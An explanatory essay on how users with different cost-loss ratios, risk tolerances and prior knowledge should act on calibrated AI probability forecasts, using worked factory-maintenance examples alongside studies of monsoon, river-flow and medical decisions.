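# Using AI probabilities when users differ in risk tolerance and prior knowledge

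## From a probability to a decision

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services issued such forecasts long before machine learning, and AI systems now produce them for weather, industrial equipment, medical diagnoses and the correctness of their own answers. Decision theory connects these probabilities to actions by studying what a person should do under uncertainty, given what they believe and what they stand to gain or lose. Its applied branch, decision analysis, also covers the value of gathering more information before choosing. Both matter for AI forecasts because many people usually receive the same probability, and the right action can differ between them. For example, a 30% chance of a breakdown can justify stopping the production line in one factory but not in another.

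The operator is the organisation that runs or supplies an AI system and decides how people see its probabilities. A user is a person or organisation that acts on the output and bears the result. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly forecasts of the local start of the monsoon rains to 38 million farmers. The ministry was the operator and each farmer was a user. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues built the forecasts from two AI weather models and a statistical model of past seasons, as they describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). The farmers got probabilities rather than a planting date because whether to plant after the first rain depends on things a forecaster cannot see from a distance, such as whether the farm has irrigation or whether someone in the household earns a wage elsewhere.

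Users also have existing knowledge, which shapes their prior, the probability they would assign without the new information. Aitken and colleagues calculate that in one region of India, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, because in most years they have started by then. But a farmer looking at a dry field on 26 June knows they haven't started yet, and taking that into account raises the chance to 42%. A forecast has to improve on the baseline, which is the information and default action a user would rely on without it. An operator who used 9% as the baseline would be crediting the forecast with information that farmers already had.

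The calibration and informativeness of the forecasts also matter. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) says that events with a predicted probability of 80% should happen about 80% of the time. Forecasts are informative to the extent that they separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores every observation and always states the overall frequency of the event. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who knew the local climate.

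Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to a particular user. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule in decision theory is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that hiring an umbrella costs 2 euros, that the chance of rain is 30%, and that a soaking is as bad to you as losing 10 euros. Going without an umbrella is then as bad as losing 3 euros on average, so you hire one. A user who cares only about the average, and not about how widely the results vary around it, is risk-neutral. Simeone shows that if such a user has the correct probabilities of the possible states given the observations, they gain nothing from seeing the raw observations too.

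### The cost-loss rule

The simplest decision problem of this kind has one event and two actions. A user can pay a cost C for protection. If the user does not pay and the event happens, the user suffers a loss L, which protection would have prevented. Now take all the occasions on which a calibrated forecast gives the event probability p. Protecting on every one of them costs C each time. Never protecting costs L in a fraction p of them and nothing in the rest, which averages p × L. Protection is cheaper when C is less than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

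p > C/L.

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. A user's action threshold is the probability above which that user does better by acting. For a risk-neutral user, the threshold equals C/L.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model behind this rule to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. Developers of AI weather models now use it to judge whether their forecasts would be useful to people with different stakes. *GenCast* (2023), which presents one such model, applies it to users ranging from those who will act on a small probability of a severe event to those who will act only when the event is close to certain.

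The rule can recommend protecting against an unlikely event. A user with a ratio of 0.05 should protect at a forecast of 6%, even though the protection will turn out to be unnecessary on 94 of every 100 such occasions. The few studies of real decisions that Richardson found report low ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority with that last ratio should send out the lorries at a 13% chance of ice. People who wait until an event is "more likely than not" act as if their ratio were 0.5, which would be an expensive mistake for most of these decisions.

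The threshold depends only on the ratio of the expense to the loss it prevents. A user who can spend 100 euros to prevent a loss of 1,000 has the same threshold as one who can spend 100,000 to prevent a loss of a million. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on an AI system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, therefore sets the loss to 1 and measures every expense as a fraction of it.

Protection often prevents only part of the loss. Richardson works through the general case, in which each combination of action and outcome has its own expense, and finds that the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. If sandbags cost 1,000 euros and reduce flood damage from 10,000 euros to 6,000, they prevent 4,000 euros of damage, so the threshold is 25%. Users who divide by the full 10,000 euros get a threshold of 10% and protect too readily.

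To measure what a forecast adds, we also need to know the user's average expense without it. According to ECMWF, the European weather centre, a user who knows only the base rate (the fraction of all occasions on which the event happens) does best to always protect if C/L is below the base rate and never protect if it is above. The average expense is then C or (base rate × L), whichever is smaller. With a perfect forecast, the user would pay C only on the occasions when the event is going to happen.

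### A machine that fails one week in five

In this invented example, a company supplies an AI system that monitors one type of industrial machine. Every Sunday the system gives the probability that the machine will fail in the coming week. Many factories run this type of machine, and in all of them it fails in 20% of weeks. The factories know this base rate and have no other information, so their prior is 20%. A factory can service the machine on Monday morning at a cost C, which prevents failure that week. A failure costs L.

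The system gives a 5% probability of failure in 60% of weeks, 30% in another 30% of weeks, and 80% in the remaining 10%. It is calibrated, so if nobody services the machine, the machine fails in 5%, 30% and 80% of those weeks respectively. The overall failure rate is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 20%, which matches the base rate.

Take a factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25, and count everything in units of the loss L. Without the forecast, servicing every week would cost 0.25 per week and never servicing costs 0.20, so the factory never services. With the forecast it applies the rule. It leaves the machine alone when the system gives 5%, which costs 0.05 on average in those weeks, and it services at 30% and at 80%, which costs 0.25. The average expense is

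0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.13.

That is 0.07 less than before. If a failure costs 10,000 euros, the forecast saves this factory 700 euros a week.

The same arithmetic for other factories gives the following, again per week and as a fraction of L:

| Cost-loss ratio | Habit without the forecast | Services when the forecast is | Expense without | Expense with | Value of the forecast | Value of a perfect forecast |
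|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | always service | 5%, 30% or 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | always service | 30% or 80% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | either | 30% or 80% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | never service | 30% or 80% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | never service | 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | never service | never | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |

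Two of these factories gain nothing from the system, even though it is calibrated and fairly informative. At a ratio of 0.02, servicing is so cheap that even a 5% chance of failure justifies it, so the factory services every week with or without the forecast. At 0.9, servicing is so expensive that even an 80% chance of failure does not justify it, so the factory still never services. Information has value only if it can change an action, and none of the three probabilities can change what these two factories do. The first factory would benefit only from a system that sometimes gave a calibrated probability below 2%, and the second only from one that sometimes gave a calibrated probability above 90%.

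The others gain only in weeks when the forecast changes what they would do by habit. The gain in each such week is the distance between the forecast and the ratio. The factory with a ratio of 0.25 never services by habit, so it changes its action at forecasts of 30% and 80% and gains 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.25) + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.07. The factory with a ratio of 0.5 changes its action only at 80% and gains 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.03.

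The factory at 0.1 also gains 0.03, but by servicing less often. It used to service every week and never had a breakdown. With the forecast, it skips servicing in the 60% of weeks when the probability is 5%, which saves money but results in a breakdown in 3% of all weeks. An auditor who counted only breakdowns would conclude that the AI system had done harm, although the factory is better off.

The forecast's value is highest, at 0.09, for a user whose ratio equals the base rate of 0.2. This user is undecided between the two habits, so the least evidence is needed to change their decision, and either habit is expensive. The same peak appears if the cost of servicing rises slowly from zero. While the ratio is below 0.2, the user without the forecast pays each increase every week, but the user with the forecast pays it only in the weeks when they service, so the gap between their costs widens.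 Above 0.2, the user without the forecast has stopped servicing and no longer pays the increases. The user with the forecast still pays them when they service, so the gap narrows.

Richardson derives this hump, with its peak at the base rate, for forecasts in general and not just for the invented numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) finds it in the output of a recent AI weather system. Both also find that users whose ratios fall outside a certain range get no benefit. In Richardson's data on a conventional yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit a perfect forecast would have given them, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

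Probabilities widen the range of ratios for which a forecast has value. AI weather systems commonly obtain probabilities from an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same day, by taking the share of forecasts in which the event occurs. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* reports that the ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, against 0.06 to 0.56 for a single forecast. The gain at the lower end is small, but it covers the ratios of raisin growers and orchard owners.

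### The value of information

What the table lists under "value of the forecast" is a special case of a general quantity. The value of information is how much better a user expects to do with a forecast than with the baseline alone. Write m for a message the user might receive, a for an action, s for the state of the world and u(a, s) for the user's utility. Then

value = Σ P(m) × max over a of E[u(a, s) | m] − max over a of E[u(a, s)],

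where the sum runs over all possible messages and E stands for the expected value. In the first term the user sees the message and then picks the best action for it. In the second the user has to pick one action for all occasions. For the factories, m is one of three probabilities, a is to service or not, s is whether the machine would fail, and u is minus the expense.

The value cannot fall below zero for a user who chooses well, because they can always ignore the message and do what they would have done without it. A user who chooses badly can end up worse off. If the factory with a ratio of 0.5 is too cautious and services at every 30% forecast as well as at 80%, its weekly expense is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23, compared with 0.20 without the AI system.

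The concept comes from the decision analysts of the 1950s and 1960s, who measured it in different ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes their measures. In 1959, Robert Schlaifer used the expected gain in money. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility, as in the formula above. In 1967, Ronald Howard used the buying price, which is the most the user should be willing to pay for the information before seeing it.

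For a risk-neutral user, the gain in utility and the buying price are equivalent, and the factory that saves 700 euros a week should pay up to 700 euros a week for the system. For other users, the two measures can differ and even rank two sources of information in opposite orders. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of two departments in one company that share the same attitude to risk. Over a range of risk tolerance, one department's information has the larger gain in utility while the other's has the higher buying price. A company that wants to compare reports from its departments therefore has to tell them which measure to use, and the paper advises against using the gain in utility.

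The value of a forecast depends on what users do with it, so an operator can raise that value without making the forecasts more accurate. Nelson and Winter (1960) reached the same conclusion about weather forecasts in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, written at the RAND Corporation. They thought forecasters could communicate their inferences in a better form, even if their forecasting skill did not improve.

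So far the factories have differed only in their costs. Real users also differ in at least two other ways, risk tolerance and prior knowledge, and both can change how useful the same probability is to them.

A user's decision also depends on risk tolerance. Aitken and colleagues describe two farmers who face a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start. The one whose livelihood depends on the crop may find planting too risky, while the one with a secure income outside farming may go ahead. By the cost-loss rule, a small workshop with a ratio of 0.1 should not service its machine when the chance of a breakdown is 5%. But if one breakdown would mean missing the payroll, the owner may well prefer to pay for the service. Richardson suspects that most users are averse to risk, and notes that such users act at lower probabilities than their costs and losses alone would suggest. If the workshop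 services the machine even at 5%, however, it does so every week, and the forecast is worth nothing to it, although it was worth 0.03 to a risk-neutral factory with the same costs.

Users also differ in prior knowledge. All the factories started from the 20% base rate, but a machine operator at one of them may have heard a bearing grinding since Thursday and put the chance of a failure at 50%. On Sunday the AI system gives 5%. If its sensors picked up the noise and the system allowed for it, she has good reason to lower her estimate a lot. If the sensors missed the noise, the 5% is an average over many weeks, most of them without grinding.

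## How risk tolerance changes what a forecast is worth

For a risk-neutral user, a 5% chance of losing 10,000 euros is as bad as a certain loss of 500 euros. The workshop that might miss its payroll is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average result. Risk aversion concerns gambles with known probabilities, while disliking a gamble because its probabilities are unknown is called ambiguity aversion. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, note that most decision makers are risk-averse when the stakes are high, but that almost every study of the economic value of river forecasts had assumed they were not.

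Decision theory represents risk aversion by the shape of the utility function. Let u(x) be the utility of ending the week with wealth x. For a risk-averse user, u(x) flattens as x grows, so losing 1,000 euros lowers utility more than gaining 1,000 euros raises it. An even chance of winning or losing 1,000 euros therefore lowers expected utility, and the user would pay something to avoid it.

### The threshold for a risk-averse user

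Take a user with wealth W who can pay C to prevent a loss L. Protecting leaves W − C for certain. Not protecting leaves W with probability 1 − p and W − L with probability p. The user should protect when

u(W − C) > (1 − p) × u(W) + p × u(W − L).

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = [u(W) − u(W − C)] / [u(W) − u(W − L)].

The numerator is the utility the user gives up by paying for protection, and the denominator is the utility the user loses in a failure. If u is a straight line, both are proportional to the money involved and the threshold is C/L again. If u flattens as wealth grows, each additional euro lost reduces utility by more than the one before, because the user is already poorer. The average euro of the loss L therefore reduces utility by more than the average euro of the smaller cost C, so the threshold falls below C/L.

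To get numbers we need a particular curve. A common choice is u(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the user's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich the user is. Matte and colleagues think it suits public bodies, since a city does not start gambling with its residents' safety when its finances improve. With this curve W cancels out, and if we count money in units of L the threshold becomes

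p* = (e^(aC) − 1) / (e^a − 1).

If the factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 is risk-neutral, it acts when the forecast probability reaches 25%. Its threshold falls to about 10% (0.649 / 6.389) with risk aversion a = 2, and to 1.7% with a = 5.

For a risk-averse user, the threshold depends on the size of the loss as well as the ratio of C to L. Suppose a = 2 describes an owner who stands to lose 10,000 euros. If the same owner could lose only 1,000 euros and protection cost 250, the ratio would still be 0.25, but a would be 0.2 in units of the smaller loss. The threshold would then be 23%, close to the 25% given by the cost-loss rule. The rule therefore remains a good approximation for losses that the user can easily absorb.

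### The factories again, in certainty equivalents

Utility has no natural unit, so to compare factories we turn it back into money. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain expense is the sure expense that the user finds exactly as bad. With CARA utility it equals (1/a) × ln E[e^(aX)], where X is the expense. For a factory that never services its machine and has a = 2, this is

½ × ln(0.8 + 0.2 × e²) = 0.41.

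For this factory, a 20% chance of losing L is as bad as a certain expense of 0.41 L, about twice the average loss. The forecast is worth the certainty equivalent of the expense without it minus the certainty equivalent with it. Under CARA, this difference is also the most the factory would pay for the forecast.

The factory with a ratio of 0.25 and a = 2 has a threshold of 10%. The base rate of 20% is above that, so without the forecast the factory carries out the service every week, at a cost of 0.25 a week. With the forecast, it can skip the service in the 60% of weeks when the system gives a probability of 5%. This lowers its certainty equivalent from 0.25 to 0.186, so the forecast is worth about 0.064, compared with 0.07 for the risk-neutral factory with the same costs.

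At a ratio of 0.5, the threshold is 27%. Without the forecast, this factory never services, and its certainty equivalent is a loss of 0.41. With the forecast, it services when the forecast is 30% or 80%, which reduces that loss to 0.315. The forecast is therefore worth about 0.096, three times its value to the risk-neutral factory.

| Cost-loss ratio | Threshold, a = 2 | Threshold, a = 5 | Value, risk-neutral | Value, a = 2 | Value, a = 5 |
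|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 7.6% | 0.03 | 0.096 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 60% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The two factories use the forecast in opposite ways. The factory at 0.25 normally buys protection and uses the forecast to skip it in quiet weeks. This saves money but exposes the factory to a 5% chance of failure, which its owner considers as bad as a sure expense of 0.14. The factory at 0.5 normally goes without protection and uses the forecast to decide when to buy it. Its failures fall from 20% of weeks to 3%, and a risk-averse owner will pay a lot for that, even though the average weekly expense rises from 0.20 to 0.23.

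But the value doesn't keep rising with risk aversion. At a = 5, the factory at 0.5 now also skips services, but only when the system gives 5%, and the value falls back to 0.042. The factory at 0.25 always services, because none of the three forecasts is below 1.7%, so the system is worth nothing to it.

Risk aversion raises the range of cost-loss ratios for which this forecast is useful. Risk-neutral factories benefit if their ratio is between 0.05 and 0.80. With a = 2 the range is 0.14 to 0.91, and with a = 5 it is 0.42 to 0.96. The ratio at which the forecast is worth most also rises, from 0.20 to 0.41 and then to 0.68. Once owners are cautious enough, they buy cheap protection regardless of the forecast and start to find expensive protection worth buying in the riskiest weeks.

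### When acting is the gamble

In all these cases acting removes the risk. Planting a crop early has the opposite effect, because the farmer who waits keeps the seed and the farmer who plants may lose it. Suppose that planting after the first rain gains an amount G if the rains continue and loses D if they stop. The farmer should plant if the probability that the rains continue is above

[u(W) − u(W − D)] / [u(W + G) − u(W − D)].

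If G and D are equal, a risk-neutral farmer plants when the probability that the rains will continue is above 50%. For a farmer with CARA utility and a = 2, with the amount at stake as the unit of money, the threshold is 88%. The probability premium is the extra probability of winning, above 50%, that a risk-averse person demands before taking a bet with equal gain and loss. It can explain why the two Indian farmers disagreed about planting when the rains had a 70% chance of continuing.

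Protection that sometimes fails is itself a gamble. If a service costs 0.25 but prevents only half of the failures, a risk-neutral factory should buy it above a 50% chance of failure. With a = 2 the threshold rises to 58%, because the worst outcome is paying for the service and having the breakdown anyway. With a = 5 the factory should never buy it. So an operator that knows only that its users are cautious can't tell whether they will act sooner or later than the cost-loss rule suggests. It also has to know which of the available actions leaves them exposed to the worst loss.

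### Why there is no general rule

There is no general theorem that risk-averse people value information more, or that they value it less, and *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows why. Whitmeyer asks when a change to someone's decision problem makes every possible source of information more valuable to them, whatever their prior. Let V(p) be the user's expected utility from the best action at belief p. For a risk-neutral factory, V falls as p rises, because failures become more likely, until the threshold where the factory starts to service, and is flat after that. Information is valuable because of this bend. If all the beliefs that a forecast can produce lie on one side of it, the forecast never changes the action.

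Whitmeyer proves that a change makes all information more valuable if and only if the new V minus the old V is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Risk aversion fails this test for the factories because it moves the bend in V. At a ratio of 0.25, the bend moves from 25% to 10% when a = 2. The difference then bends downwards at 25%, because the old V bends upwards there and the new V doesn't bend.

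Whether a factory gains from a forecast depends on both its risk tolerance and the prior. If the prior is 25% and the system will give either 20% or 30%, the risk-neutral factory gains because it services only at 30%. The risk-averse factory services in both cases, so it gains nothing. If the prior is 10% and the system will give either 5% or 15%, the risk-averse factory gains because it services only at 15%, while the risk-neutral factory gains nothing because it never services.

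Whitmeyer's general result is that, for any decision with a finite number of actions, neither more risk aversion nor more love of risk makes all information more valuable, except in cases that a tiny change in the payoffs would eliminate. This is compatible with the factory at 0.5, which values one particular forecast more, at one particular prior, when it is risk-averse. He also finds that a CARA user who becomes poorer gets more utility from any information, but this reflects the units of utility. Wealth cancels out of the certainty equivalents above, so the poorer user would pay no more for the forecast than before.

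De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, analyze an insurance problem in which the client's risk aversion stays fixed and only the prior varies. The client has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility and can insure a good against total loss. The insurer charges a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to the cover. The client buys no cover if the probability of loss is below a threshold, and above it buys an amount that depends on the probability. The client then receives news that raises or lowers the probability by a small amount ε, with equal chances.

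For a client below the threshold, sufficiently small news is worthless, since even bad news won't make them insure. For a client exactly at the threshold, the value of news is proportional to its size, ε, because it settles whether they insure. For a client who is already insured, the value is proportional to ε², because they only adjust their cover a little. Halving the size of the news therefore halves its value for the client at the threshold and cuts it to a quarter for the insured client. The formula for the best cover also implies that the adjustment is inversely proportional to risk aversion. Very risk-averse clients who insure at all hold nearly full cover whatever they hear, like the factory that services every week.

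In medicine, too, risk aversion can raise or lower the value of information. Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, models doctors who hesitate to switch to a new treatment that is better on average. Some value further information more than a risk-neutral doctor would and order too many tests. Others value it less and refuse both the new treatment and the tests that might persuade them. These cases are theoretical, and Smith does not estimate how common each one is.

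### Evidence from a river

How much this matters in practice depends on the forecasts and the losses. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, tested it with river-flow forecasts for Biggara, a station on the Murray River in Australia, upstream of a major reservoir. They devised a measure, relative utility value, that puts users with different risk attitudes on one scale:

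(utility with baseline − utility with forecast) / (utility with baseline − utility with perfect forecast).

This measure is 1 if the forecast is as good as perfect information, 0 if it is no better than the baseline and negative if it is worse. For a risk-neutral user with a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no forecast, it reduces to the older measure that Richardson used for rain. When the user changes from risk-neutral to a = 2, the invented forecast's value falls from 0.47 to 0.38 for the factory at 0.25 and rises from 0.30 to 0.43 for the factory at 0.5.

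The forecasts started on the first of each month from 1991 to 2012 and ran up to 30 days ahead. Each consisted of 100 possible sequences of river flow. For every day, Laugesen and colleagues calculated how much a simulated user should spend on preventing damage, given the forecast and the user's risk aversion, then used the observed flow to calculate how well that user did. They used CARA utility with the risk aversion coefficient a set to 0, 0.3, 1 and 5, and the largest possible damage scaled to 1. These users would pay 0%, 15%, 43% and 86% of that largest amount, respectively, to avoid a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing it.

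Risk aversion made little difference when users faced a yes-or-no decision about whether the flow would be in its top 10%, and a moderate difference when they distinguished five levels of flow. When they could match their spending to any level of flow, it made a large difference to the most risk-averse users. More risk aversion also shifted the benefit towards users with expensive protection, as it does for the factories.

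To find out why the effect varied so much, Laugesen and colleagues returned to the yes-or-no decision, fixed the cost-loss ratio at 0.2 and varied the flow threshold that defined the event. For thresholds below about 70 cubic metres per second, which the river exceeds 2% of the time, risk-averse and risk-neutral users got almost the same value. For higher thresholds, risk-averse users got more value, and the gap grew with the threshold. The top-10% decision had used a threshold of only 32 cubic metres per second, at which the assumed damage is small. A CARA user is nearly risk-neutral about small losses, as in the example of the owner who could lose 1,000 euros instead of 10,000.

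Laugesen and colleagues conclude that forecasts are "typically more valuable" for risk-averse users, by an amount that depends on the decision. The qualifier matters because they studied one river, with one assumed damage curve and unusually good forecasts. They found the pattern at most cost-loss ratios but not at very high or low ones. They also acknowledge that people often depart from expected utility. Forecasts could well be less valuable to risk-averse users than to others if the forecasts were weaker or protection were cheap.

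Their results support the earlier point about thresholds. Risk-neutral users who acted whenever the probability exceeded their cost-loss ratio did about as well as those who used the whole forecast to calculate the best amount to spend. The two methods were not equivalent for risk-averse users, as one would expect if the ratio is the wrong threshold for them.

Risk aversion also changes which forecast errors do the most harm. Matte and colleagues compared three forecasting systems for the Montmorency, a flood-prone river in Quebec. For a risk-averse decision maker, a system's value depended closely on how reliable its forecasts of the highest flows were. Similarly, the factory at 0.25 needs the system to distinguish 20% from 30% if it is risk-neutral, but 5% from 15% if a = 2. Failures are rare in that lower range, so there are fewer of them to check the forecasts against.

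### Whose risk attitude should count

Anyone who sets a threshold for other people also chooses a risk attitude for them, often without saying so. The authority that manages the Murray–Darling basin told Laugesen and colleagues that it uses fixed probability thresholds for operational decisions, with some risk aversion built in implicitly. Health agencies usually assume risk neutrality when they decide which treatments to fund.

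There is a good case for risk neutrality when one organisation bears many small, independent losses, because the losses largely average out. Suppose a company owns 100 of the machines, each with a ratio of 0.5 and a loss of 10,000 euros per failure. If it services machines at a forecast of 30% as well as at 80%, as a cautious owner would, its average cost is 2,300 euros per machine per week. Servicing only at 80% reduces that to 1,700 euros. Over a year the bolder policy saves about 3.1 million euros on average, and if failures are independent, the saving will be within 400,000 euros of that figure in about 19 years out of 20.

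The spread of the total in euros still grows with the number of machines, even though it shrinks relative to the total, so averaging does not remove the risk. Under CARA, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so a company that kept the workshop's a = 2 for every 10,000 euros would still service at 30% however many machines it had. Few boards would defend giving up a nearly certain three million euros for that reason, so it makes sense for a large company to use a much smaller a for a single breakdown.

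The argument fails if the losses happen at the same time. If all 100 machines have bearings from one faulty batch, a forecast of 30% may mean a 30% chance that every one of them fails in the same week, at a cost of a million euros. Floods also hit a whole town at once. An AI system can itself make losses coincide. When one system monitors every machine, a type of fault that it can't detect in one factory will go undetected in all of them.

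A separate problem arises when the organisation decides but other people bear the result. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, gives the example of two equally expensive treatments. Treatment A gives each patient 2 extra years of healthy life for certain. Treatment B gives each patient a 50% chance of 5 extra years and otherwise nothing. For 10,000 patients, A yields 20,000 years and B yields about 25,000, with practically no chance of falling below A. A health ministry looking at the total would choose B, even though every patient might prefer A.

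Thoma accepts that the risk nearly disappears across the population but replies that each patient still faces it in full. The population's total health matters because patients' health matters to them, so it can't justify ignoring how they would choose for themselves. People who face many small gambles have a reason to be risk-neutral, since they will almost certainly gain overall, but few people face life-changing treatments often enough for this reason to apply. She also rejects risk neutrality as a fair compromise between cautious and adventurous patients, because most evidence suggests that cautious patients are more common.

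She also gives a real example, a 1997 study of treatments for an enlarged prostate, which compared immediate surgery with watchful waiting for an otherwise healthy man of 70. Surgery gave more healthy years on average, but watchful waiting was the better choice if the patient was even mildly to moderately risk-averse.

Smith looks at the same disagreement from the hospital's side. He thinks it is a waste for a hospital to invest in a treatment that is better on average if its doctors are too cautious to use it, and he proposes paying them to use it. That makes sense if the doctors are worried about their own reputations. But if they are cautious on behalf of patients who are cautious themselves, the payment would override the preferences that Thoma wants the health system to respect.

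I find Thoma's argument stronger for health than for money, because money can change hands.

An operator could offer to pay for its users' breakdowns for a fixed fee. It would then bear the losses itself, and could reasonably be risk-neutral about them if they were small and independent. Nobody else can bear a patient's lost years of life. If the operator leaves the losses with its users, it has no more right than a health ministry to choose their attitude to risk.

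Thoma suggests working out how a recommendation changes over a range of reasonable risk attitudes and, where it does change, leaving the choice to patients and doctors. She also wants agencies to publish the risk to individual patients. Britain's health agency, NICE, already requires estimates of how likely a treatment is to be the most cost-effective overall, but not of the spread of outcomes each patient faces.

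For the factories with a ratio of 0.5, this check is easy. None of the owners in the table should service the machine at a forecast of 5%, and all of them should at 80%. The answer depends on risk attitude only at 30%, where the risk-neutral owner should run the machine and the cautious ones should pay for the service. The operator could give everyone the same advice in 70% of weeks and leave the decision to the owners in the other 30%.

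## How prior knowledge changes what a forecast is worth

Until now every factory has known only that its machine fails in 20% of weeks. Suppose one of them fits its own vibration sensor, which is either quiet or noisy. It is quiet in the 60% of weeks when the AI system gives 5%, and noisy in the other 40%, when the system gives 30% or 80%. The machine fails in 5% of the quiet weeks. In the noisy weeks it fails at a rate of

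(0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%) / 0.4 = 42.5%.

The factory's baseline is now the sensor rather than the base rate, and the forecast is worth only what it adds to the sensor. For risk-neutral factories, per week and as a fraction of L:

| Cost-loss ratio | Expense with base rate only | Expense with sensor | Expense with forecast | Value of forecast without a sensor | Value of forecast with a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
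| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With the sensor, the factory at 0.25 already services the machine in noisy weeks and leaves it alone in quiet ones. The forecast splits the noisy weeks into 30% weeks and 80% weeks, but both are above 25%, so the factory services in both. The same is true of the factory at 0.1. For the factory at 0.5, the sensor is useless on its own because 42.5% is too low to justify a service. That factory never serviced before it had the forecast, so it still saves 0.03 by servicing in the 80% weeks.

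The sensor therefore changes which factories benefit from the forecast and by how much. Without the sensor, the forecast helps factories with ratios between 0.05 and 0.80, and its value peaks at 0.09 for a ratio of 0.2. The sensor narrows the range to between 0.30 and 0.80, moves the peak to a ratio of 0.425, and lowers it to under 0.04. An operator who assumed that its customers knew only the base rate would advertise a saving of 700 euros a week to the factory at 0.25, even though that factory would save nothing.

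### When a calibrated forecast does harm

A user who reasons well can ignore an unhelpful forecast, but one who takes forecasts at face value lets them replace what they already knew.

Suppose the operator supplies a system that forecasts a 20% chance of failure every week. The system is calibrated, because the machine does fail in 20% of weeks. With its sensor, the factory at 0.25 has an average expense of 0.13. If its manager acts on the new forecast alone, the factory stops servicing altogether, because 20% is below its threshold of 25%, and its average expense rises to 0.20.

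More informative systems can do harm too. A system that gives 80% in the same 10% of weeks as before and 13.3% in all the others is also calibrated. With it, a face-value factory at 0.25 would service only in the 80% weeks, and its expense would be 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.133 = 0.145, which is worse than the 0.13 it achieved with the sensor alone. The same system would help a face-value factory at 0.5, lowering its expense from 0.20 to 0.17.

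*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument with a doctor who sees an AI system's probability of a disease and knows things about the patient that the system does not. The system is calibrated over the information it has, but not necessarily over that information combined with the doctor's. The loss from adopting the system's probability is greatest when the doctor's own information settles the question and the system's inputs are worthless. In the factory at 0.25, for example, an engineer who always knew whether the machine was about to fail would spend 0.25 in a fifth of weeks, or 0.05 on average. Adopting the constant 20% would raise her average cost to 0.20.

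If users have no information that the system lacks, they should take a calibrated probability at face value. Hullman and colleagues point to decades of studies in which statistical formulas tended to do better on average than clinicians. They think much of the argument for showing people a model's confidence depends on the unstated assumption that users have no extra information. This is often hard to check because, until recently, organisations had few methods for detecting whether their experts knew something extra.

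### Combining a forecast with your own knowledge

The standard method uses odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, then takes a simple form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this forecast if the machine is going to fail, divided by the probability of receiving it if the machine is not going to fail. In the original system, an 80% forecast comes before 8 of every 20 failures (40%) but in only 2 of every 80 weeks without a failure (2.5%), so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.025 = 16.

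A user doesn't normally see those frequencies, but can recover the ratio from two published numbers. The forecast of 80% is itself the result of starting from the 20% base rate and multiplying the odds, so

likelihood ratio = odds of the forecast / odds of the base rate = 4 / 0.25 = 16.

Suppose a factory has just rebuilt its machine. Its engineer puts the chance of failure at 5%, based on earlier rebuilds, and the AI system has no record of the work. On Sunday the system gives an 80% chance of failure. Her prior odds are 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 16 gives 0.84, a probability of about 46%. She should take the warning seriously without adopting the 80% as her own estimate, because it describes an average machine with those readings.

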